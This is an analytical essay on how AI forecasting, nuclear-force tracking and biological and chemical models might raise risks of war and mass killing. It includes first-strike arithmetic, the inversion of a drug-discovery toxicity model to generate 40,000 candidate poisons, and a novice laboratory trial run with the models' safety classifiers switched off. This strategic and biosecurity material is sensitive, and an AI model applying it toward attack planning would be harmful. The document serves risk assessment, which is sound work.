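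Suppose two rival states, Red and Blue, each forecast the chance that the other will attack within a year. Each would put it at 2% if the other's forces were at rest. When a state's forecast rises, it raises its alert level, and the other side takes that alert as a sign of a coming attack. Both update at the same time, using this rule:

new forecast = 2% + *k* × the other side's last forecast

The number *k* combines how strongly one state's alert level responds to its forecast with how much the other state reads into the alert.

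| *k* for both states | Start | After 5 updates | After 10 updates | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.0% | Settles at 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9.4% | 13.7% | Settles at 20% |
| 1.2 | 2% | 19.9% | 64.3% | Climbs to 100% |

The two forecasts settle if *k* is below 1 and keep rising otherwise. If the states have different values of *k*, the forecasts settle only if the product of those values is below 1. With a jumpy Red at a *k* of 1.5 and a calmer Blue at 0.5, Red's forecast settles at 20% and Blue's at 12%. If Blue notices Red's alert but leaves its own forces as they are, roughly as Perroots did in 1983, Red has nothing new to react to. Red's forecast then stays at 2% and Blue's stops at 3%.

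Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for repeatedly retraining a model on data that its own use has produced. The process settles if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). If any of these conditions fails, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the positive result to any algorithm that keeps learning as data arrive, however the data respond, provided that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model over time.

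But a stable forecast can still be dangerous. In the second row of the table, both states' forecasts settle at 20%. If alerts make war that much more likely, for example because nervous commanders have armed aircraft ready to take off, the forecast is accurate. Yet 18 of the 20 percentage points exist only because the two states were forecasting and reacting. In the extreme case, a forecast of certain war that always provoked one would be perfectly accurate. Testing a warning system for accuracy would therefore not reveal this danger.

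A system retrained on data from a tense year would treat the enemy's reactions to alerts by the system's own side as signs of hostility, unless its engineers also recorded what their own side had done. American intelligence had this gap in the 1980s. Many officials told the Board that they could not match secret US military activity with Soviet moves that might have been a response to it.

### Better forecasts and the reasons for war

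So far, the danger has come from states misreading each other. Accurate forecasts could remove some causes of war but strengthen others. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, helps to show how. Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both could do better by agreeing in advance to the likely result.

Suppose Red and Blue dispute a territory worth 100 points. Red would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 15 points by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 points to Red and 40 − 15 = 25 to Blue. Both sides would prefer any deal that gives Red between 45 and 75 points to war.

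One reason they may fail to reach a deal is that each has private information about its own strength and an incentive to exaggerate it. If Blue wrongly believes that it would win 75% of the time, it expects 60 points from war and will offer Red no more than 40. Red wants at least 45, so they fight. A forecast that gave both sides the true odds would again leave deals that both prefer to war. This is the best argument that forecasting can promote peace, although a state with a good private forecast may not want to share it, and its rival may not believe it.

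Another reason is that states can't always commit to keeping a deal. Suppose an excellent forecast shows that Red's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 20% within five years. By then, Blue would give up at most 35 points to avoid a war. Blue may promise more today, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. If we ignore what the territory yields in the meantime, Red does better by fighting now for an expected 45 points. With a vaguer forecast, Red might have been willing to wait.

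VRYAN was designed to produce this second kind of forecast, so making it more accurate would not necessarily have made it safer. The Board thought that an accurate version would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. US simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been far more than any American president could have been willing to absorb, although a planner might have taken the figure as a sign that time to act was running out.

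The main objection to applying Fearon's second argument to nuclear states is how destructive nuclear war would be. If each side lost 100 points in a war instead of 15, fighting now would be worth −40 to Red, and even a poor deal in five years would be much better. Leaders would be tempted to attack before the window closed only if they believed that striking first would spare them most of the retaliation, or that the enemy was going to attack anyway. A forecast of attack directly affects the second belief.

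### What current systems can forecast

Today's systems mostly forecast smaller and more frequent events. ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The forecasts cover whole countries and, in some regions, squares about 55 kilometres across. Such forecasts are easier to make because places with fighting this month usually have fighting next month. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting an outbreak in a country with no recent violence the hard problem of conflict prediction.

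Raven Sentry was a US project to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. It combined records of past attacks with news reports, social media, satellite images and weather data. Colonel Thomas Spahr described it in the US Army journal Parameters in 2024. By October 2020, about 70% of the attacks to which the system gave its highest rating, a probability of 80% to 90%, took place. That is a useful result, though the system was somewhat overconfident and the figure doesn't include attacks it missed. The 70% is also hard to interpret, because if troops reacted to a warning and the insurgents stayed away, the warning would count as false.

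The Global Information Dominance Experiments come closer to great-power warning. US Northern Command began running them with other commands around the end of 2020, using software that looked for changes in data from satellites and other sensors. General Glen VanHerck, then head of the command, said in 2021 that the software could give leaders days of warning instead of minutes or hours. One of his examples was a change in the number of cars in a car park at a rival's base. The KGB had the same idea, but its officers counted the cars themselves. VanHerck's claims did not cover how often the warnings were right.

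Language models can also forecast events from written questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with people on topics including armed conflict, economics and politics. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, scored 0.081. From the trend in scores, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, so newer models may already have done so.

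### From frequent events to a great-power war

These results are little guide to how accurately a model would forecast a war between great powers. Conflict researchers have detailed data on violence from 1989 onwards, roughly 80,000 country-months, but no two great powers fought each other directly in that period. A model can learn from these data how a civil war spreads across a province, but they contain far less information about how a nuclear state behaves just before attacking another.

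Scoring forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. If the true chance of a great-power war is 1% a year, there is about a 60% chance that 50 years will pass without one. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% every year would have a slightly worse Brier score than one who said that war was impossible. Good scores on thousands of other questions are some evidence of sound judgement, but a forecaster can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong about one rare kind of event.

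The feedback is also different, because insurgents in Afghanistan had little chance to see Raven Sentry's users react to a forecast, whereas a great power has satellites and spies to watch for such reactions. The *k* in the Red and Blue example may therefore be close to zero for the systems that researchers can test and much larger for the ones that matter most. An accurate warning may also change nothing. In the weeks before February 2022, the US government publicly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway.

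In 1984 American analysts firmly concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The Board recommended that analysts instead set out each major interpretation, estimate its probability, and assess the harm of wrongly rejecting it. As with the launch classifier's threshold, even an unlikely interpretation can be worth acting on if wrongly rejecting it would do far more harm than wrongly accepting it.

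The same method would suit a state using software to forecast an attack on itself, if the software also estimated how the state's own response would change the danger. An estimate that the chance of attack is 5% if forces stay in barracks and 15% if they go on alert is much more useful to a leader than a single figure of 10%. It is harder to produce, because the software would need data on how the enemy had reacted to earlier alerts, and neither side has many examples.

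## Could better tracking of nuclear forces make a first strike tempting?

Leaders find a warning of attack far less frightening if they are sure that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive to retaliate. Better tracking by an enemy could take away that confidence. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, a "counterforce" attack. Some call a counterforce attack that destroys all of those weapons a "splendid first strike", because the victim could not retaliate.

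### The counterforce argument

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for example), by hiding them, and by building enough that some will survive. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining hardening and hiding. A policy brief on their research, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one US submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets.

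If silos are no longer safe, retaliation depends on missiles on trucks and in submarines. The argument holds that machine learning systems make these missiles easier to find because they can sort through more satellite images, radio intercepts and sonar recordings than human analysts can.

A state with good tracking may be tempted to strike in a crisis. A state that fears losing its weapons may drive its launchers out of their bases, which can look like preparation for an attack. It may also let junior officers order a launch, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, or fire early. Defense Priorities, a Washington research organisation, reports the worry that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons.

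### One hundred launchers

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a probability *p* of finding and destroying each launcher. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
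| 90%, independent | 10 | 0.003% (about 3 in 100,000) |
| 99%, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9%, independent | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% in good conditions (80% of the time), 54% in bad ones | 10 | 29% |
| 90%, with all launchers destroyed or missed together | 10 | 90% |

An attacker's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same clouds, satellites and software affect the search for every launcher. Shared errors make it more likely that an attack destroys every launcher, but they also leave many more survivors when it fails. If errors were independent, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have almost no chance of destroying them all. In the last row of the table, the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying all 100 and a 10% chance of destroying none, so the average is still ten survivors. In the row above it, bad conditions leave about 46.

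The attacker would also need to know *p*. Testers would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it was above 99%. They would have to spread these tests over many occasions, because finding 300 launchers on one clear afternoon is weak evidence that they could find them on a cloudy night. They also could not rehearse the strike itself against the real target.

### How many survivors would deter an attack?

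The answer depends on how leaders weigh the damage. Suppose they care only about how many of the 100 missiles land on their country, and let *q* be the chance that the enemy will attack first if they wait. On average, 100 × *q* missiles land if they wait, and 100 × (1 − *p*) land if they strike first. Striking first looks better once *q* is above 1 − *p*, which is 10% when *p* is 90% but only 1% when *p* is 99%. Better tracking therefore means that leaders need less fear of an attack for a first strike to seem sensible.

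If leaders think that losing one city would be almost as unacceptable as losing a hundred, they would strike only when *q* was higher than the chance that at least one launcher survives. With independent errors, that chance is 99.997% when *p* is 90% and 63% when *p* is 99%. On this view, a few surviving launchers are enough to deter almost anyone. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes a similar position, whose supporters think that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

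The second view seems closer to how leaders would think in peacetime, when no political prize is worth losing a city. It is less reassuring in a crisis, because leaders who expect war anyway will compare losing one city with losing many. It is also less reassuring if errors are shared, as in the last row of the table, where the chance that any launcher survives is only 10%.

Missile defence would also improve the attacker's odds. If interceptors had an independent 80% chance of stopping each surviving missile, an attacker with a *p* of 90% would have a 13% chance of escaping all retaliation, up from 0.003%. Decoys could easily undo that gain, since software that misclassifies one decoy as a warhead may misclassify them all.

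### Finding missiles on land

A road-mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile and can hide in a tunnel or under a bridge. Russia and China both have them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. But according to the Belfer Center brief, the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data faster.

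In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, set out the case that AI could help track nuclear forces. The United States probably collects more data than its analysts can digest, and engineers could train image classifiers on pictures of launchers, some of which China parades through Beijing. Classifiers trained on parade pictures would face distribution shift, since a launcher on parade looks very different from one under a net in a forest.

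Finding a mobile launcher once is not enough to destroy it, because it can drive away before a weapon arrives. Suppose it can travel at 60 km/h in any direction. If a satellite image is 30 minutes old when analysts start examining it, the analysis takes 20 minutes and a missile takes another 10 to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 60 km of where it was seen, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area falls to about 5,300 square kilometres. Roads would limit where the launcher could go, but to shrink the area much more the attacker would need more frequent images, weapons that can change course in flight, or bases closer to the target.

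*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a RAND Corporation model in which the number of warheads needed to destroy a launcher depends heavily on flight time. With a ten-minute flight, an attacker would need three large W88 warheads or five smaller W76s to cover one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes' flight away. Destroying 100 launchers with W88s after a ten-minute flight would therefore take 300 warheads, or 1,500 if each launcher had four decoys that the attacker couldn't tell apart from it.

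Thomas MacDonald, now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes cheap countermeasures such as decoys in a paper that Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss. Defenders can also hang netting over roads and move launchers at night or under cloud. In a war they could attack the tracking satellites, although that would itself be a serious escalation.

### Finding submarines

A submarine fleet presents far fewer targets than a force of truck-mounted missiles, but one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be worse for an attacker than missing dozens of trucks.

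Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the searcher's position. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that software searching a large area may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a target or noise. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten false contacts every hour. A higher detection threshold would reduce false contacts but miss the quietest submarines. Longer arrays of microphones and longer listening times help only until the changing ocean distorts the signal. The 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic suggests how hard these vessels are to hear.

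The submarine is also moving. Let *T* be the time a searcher would need to sweep the whole area once. In the standard formula for random search, the chance that the searcher has come within range of the submarine after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). That is 63% after one *T* and 95% after three, and it never reaches 100%.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine. Magnetic detectors work only at short range. Radar satellites can sometimes see the faint wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, but Stefanick finds no available evidence that they can reliably track one moving slowly at great depth. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar would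 improve detection, and only gradually.

Some forecasts are much bolder. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. According to Asia Times, Chinese articles have claimed that an AI-based detection system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI reply that this would require layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds of the target vessels. Even if ten submarines each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one did.

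Underwater drones that follow submarines for weeks would threaten them more than occasional detections would. If each drone held contact for ten days on average and then took a day to regain it, it would be in contact 91% of the time, and the attacker would be tracking all ten submarines at once about 39% of the time. An attacker free to choose its moment could wait until it was tracking all ten. But it would have to be sure that none of the contacts was a decoy, and a crisis might come when some submarines were not being tracked.

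Geography also affects how easily submarines can be tracked. US missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in bastions, protected waters near home, because American attack submarines could otherwise detect them as they left port. During parts of the Cold War, according to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This is good evidence that submarines are not always safe, but the Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in the exchange *Correspondence*, object that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were vulnerable.

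That objection still seems right for the United States. The risk is greater for a state with only one or two submarines at sea, and it can arise even if nobody plans a first strike. In a conventional war, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might also threaten nearby missile submarines, and China could see this as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

### Fear of a system that may not work

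RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might affect nuclear risk by 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three groups. "Complacents" thought tracking an enemy's launchers was too hard even for advanced AI, because of decoys and poor data. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, and some would never let an algorithm play any part in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" expected enemies to trick the AI, for example by feeding it misleading images.

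Participants' views on tracking differed partly by profession. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group that included a leading expert on AI-generated fake images disagreed because it thought nearly all learning systems could be deceived. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist developed the argument that states can use AI to deceive as well as to search, so uncertainty about where weapons are is likely to persist.

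Uncertainty protects the defender only if the defender believes it exists. Suppose an attacker's true *p* is 50%, but the defender thinks it is 99%. The attacker isn't tempted to strike, yet the defender expects a strike to leave it with one launcher and may act rashly in a crisis. The defender would find a denial hard to believe, and proving the system's weaknesses would help the attacker's enemies exploit them. It would be just as dangerous for the attacker to make the same mistake, because it would strike expecting one launcher to survive when fifty would.

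There is some evidence that fear of better tracking has already affected Russia's choice of nuclear weapons. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian leaders once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap their large silo-based ones, but worries about American tracking helped to change their minds. They invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which would probably have to be launched during an attack to be sure of surviving. Russia was also worried about American missile defences, so AI-assisted tracking was not the only reason for the change.

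### Disabling missiles before launch

An attacker might not need to destroy a missile if it could stop the launch. US planners call this "left of launch" because it happens before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, and says the tactic disrupted North Korean missile tests under President Obama. The term now covers sabotage, cyberattacks and air or missile strikes on launchers. A later Pentagon review made such strikes part of missile defence, which Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued amounted to describing a first-strike capability.

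Small arsenals are the most vulnerable. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 90% chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, but a 37% chance if there are a hundred. Russia and China still worry that methods developed against a smaller nuclear state could later threaten them.

A cyberattack is also the method most likely to make every missile fail at once, because one flaw in shared software could block all the launch orders. But an attacker could hardly rely on it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that testing malware on the real network would risk discovery, and that nuclear states use several separate networks with different software. British submarines also carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Even so, a cyberattack might delay a response long enough to help a wider attack.

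The larger danger may be that the victim finds the malware. Officers who discovered it in their command network would have trouble telling whether an enemy meant to stop a single missile in an emergency or to disarm them completely.

These plans also depend on judging when a launch is coming. The New Republic reports that software from Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about. The company's officials also say the software helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, which would have made an attack less tempting.

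### Could a large lead in AI end mutual deterrence?

In 2025 and 2026, the debate moved from today's image classifiers to AI that could do much of the work of scientists and engineers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford satellite constellations to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate weapons could also use much smaller warheads. A strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to order it.

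Pimpale supports his estimate of a tenfold cost reduction with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration 21% to 22%, and the direct costs of what they sold the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most of the direct costs. Pimpale expects it to remove some of them, because component prices include the makers' research and testing, but the accounts alone don't establish a tenfold reduction.

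His missile defence example requires an even larger change. It starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. Cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would only make the two equally expensive. It would take a hundredfold cut, to $100,000, to give the defender the advantage he describes.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, and it fails if enough of any one of these survive. Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with certainty. Russia is also developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, which missile defences could not stop.

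They accept that their argument is weaker if AI progress is so fast that rivals have no time to respond. The two sides differ mainly on this point. Satellites and interceptors take time to build and launch, and rivals can see this happening. A lagging state that reacted early enough could respond with decoys and more launchers. It could also adopt a policy of launching as soon as its sensors reported an attack, which is quick and cheap but would make a false alarm far more dangerous. So a large lead in AI could raise the risk of war long before it made a first strike possible.

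### Hiding, verifying and protecting

Defenders can use the same technology, and at sea they have an advantage because a state can install and repair sensors much more easily near its own coast than in distant waters. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, report that America's adversaries have already equipped their bastions with fixed and mobile sensors, backed by aircraft, ships and mines. Stefanick expects such protection to improve faster than the threat, and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. On land, a state could use image classifiers to test its camouflage and decoys, although the enemy's classifier might not make the same mistakes.

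Tracking could also help states check that others are keeping an arms-control agreement. Participants in the third RAND workshop suggested using AI for this, and one group proposed that an AI system could monitor compliance and settle disputes by itself. But a system that can count launchers may also be able to target them. Delaying the images could make them less useful for targeting while still allowing verification. A week-old image can help show how many launchers a state has, but it is almost useless for hitting one that has since moved.

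Lieber and Press conclude instead that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Cuts can make a force more vulnerable. At a *p* of 99%, reducing 100 launchers to 50 raises the chance that none survives from 37% to 61%. Cuts on both sides would also leave the attacker with fewer warheads, but they would not limit its conventional missiles or cyberweapons. It may be better to extend agreements to those weapons than to avoid cuts. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable ban that would keep weapons suited to a disarming strike from being based within a certain distance of mobile launchers. That would lengthen flight times, which better image recognition can't shorten.

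### What demonstrations would change the assessment?

The most informative test on land would be a contest between two independent teams. One would move launchers and decoys around a large area for several months, using nets, jamming and bad weather to avoid detection. The other would report the position of every launcher at random times, and judges would check whether a weapon could have reached each one before it moved. Locating every launcher on 95% of those occasions would be a serious threat, even if the search failed completely on the rest, whereas locating 95% of the launchers every time would not be, because 5% would always survive.

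At sea, the equivalent would be satellites that repeatedly found a quiet submarine moving slowly at depth, with few false contacts and without prior information about its location. A drone that followed one for a whole patrol, despite the submarine's attempts to escape, would matter even more. For missile defence, the equivalent would be software that could distinguish real warheads from decoys designed by people who had studied the software.

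Navies would probably keep a successful test of submarine tracking secret, so outsiders might have to rely on indirect signs, such as a state suddenly changing its patrols or moving warheads from submarines to other launchers. These signs are ambiguous, because a state might make the same changes out of fear of a tracking system that did not work.

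## Do predictive models in biology and chemistry put mass killing within reach of more people?

Only states can build nuclear weapons, so only a few governments could attempt a disarming strike. Chemical and biological weapons need far less industry, so a small group could in principle make one, and a contagious disease would spread on its own once released. Researchers worry that machine learning could supply the knowledge that most such groups have lacked.

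Most users of specialised models, which predict the structure, function or toxicity of molecules, are scientists. Such a model might let an expert design an agent worse than any known one. Language models explain and plan laboratory work for anyone who can type a question, so they might let more people produce an agent that experts already know how to make.

### Turning a predictor of harm into a search for harm

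Drug companies use software to propose new molecules and a toxicity model to discard those likely to poison patients. If someone sets the software to prefer high toxicity scores instead of low ones, the same model guides a search for poisons.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, altered its software to design deadly compounds while preparing a conference talk on the misuse of its technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the experiment and reports 40,000 candidates, a count repeated in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022). The software was producing deadly designs in under six hours, according to Tech Brew (2022).

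The company made none of these molecules, so nobody knows how many would be stable, possible to manufacture or as toxic as predicted. Picking the highest scores also selects for the model's errors, so the top of a list of 40,000 predictions will contain some very toxic molecules, but also the ones whose toxicity the model has overestimated most. Distribution shift makes such errors more likely for new molecules.

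von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. That seems right for most attackers, who would gain little from a new poison if they couldn't produce and spread an old one. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained chemists, released a known nerve agent in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so killing a million people would take an enormous quantity of it in many places. A global catastrophe is much more likely to come from biology.

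### Proteins and whole genomes

Predictive models in biology depend on experimental data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the study, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

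The National Academies therefore judged that models were still limited in predicting how infections cause disease. How well a virus spreads between people depends on the whole virus, its hosts' immune systems and how people behave, so no one can measure it in 200,000 safe experiments.

Models can now design more than single proteins. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models trained on genomes, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Bacteriophages have very small genomes and don't infect people, and researchers can quickly test them on bacteria in a dish. Someone designing viruses that infect people would have no such cheap and safe test. The result is still an advance on what models could do a few years ago.

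Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers should prioritize testing for abilities that could lead to pandemics or other large-scale harm. This is a sensible way to limit the testing, since almost any useful biological model has some harmful use.

### From a design to mass casualties

An attacker would need much more than a design.

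| Step | Where predictive models could help | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Proposing and ranking candidates, summarising research | Wrong predictions, scarce data on disease |
| Acquisition | Explaining what a project requires | Money, and suppliers who check orders and customers |
| Production | Explaining procedures, suggesting why something failed | Practical skill, equipment and time |
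| Testing | Predicting some properties in advance | The need for real experiments, and the danger to the people doing them |
| Release | General planning | Engineering problems and the risk of discovery |
| Spread | Estimating the course of an epidemic | Immunity, public health measures and luck |

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera expects AI to help mainly with research and planning, and points out that every step has to succeed. Seven steps with a 50% chance of success each give less than a 1% chance overall. She concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if a language model helps with some steps.

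The arithmetic is right, but small odds can still rise a lot. If AI raised the chance of success from 50% to 75% at three of the seven steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 2.6%. A single attempt would still almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded would rise from about 15% to 41%. The risk therefore depends on both how many people try and how capable each one is. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that real attackers can retry a failed step.

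In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will give malicious people of average ability the intelligence they lack. AI might also tempt people who would never have tried without it, although nobody has good data on that.

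### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received safety training but no scientific instruction.

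Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Both groups worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

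| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |

The models therefore made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but they may have helped with parts of the work. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that the language-model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with the models modestly lowering the success rate or greatly raising it.

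So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff included a co-author of the trial, says the result nevertheless led several experts to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

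The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had free equipment and materials, never had to hide what they were doing, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home, get help from other people or choose their own schedule, and a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks. The trial did not cover testing, release or spread.

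### Missing skill or bad advice?

Many biologists think that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and can't easily write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone more experienced. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. A textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

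Some of the trial's results support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate manual technique. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using the models came to think less of them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

But in one task, growing cells, more than half of the internet group succeeded with no teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard for beginners because it depends so much on tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue more generally that information technology has already partly eroded tacit knowledge.

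*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the trial, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. It examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen the right materials. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which makes practical skill look like the main obstacle.

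Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

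Rodriguez and colleagues say that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new laboratory trial of novices using these models to find a larger effect, but no such trial appears to have been published as of November 2026.

Computer-based tests show larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and on some tests outperformed experts. One of these tests has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

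The novices achieved only about half of what the models could do, which suggests they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Better interfaces might close that gap even if the models do not improve. But the laboratory trial is the better guide to practical work, because answering a question about a failed experiment is different from repeating the experiment successfully.

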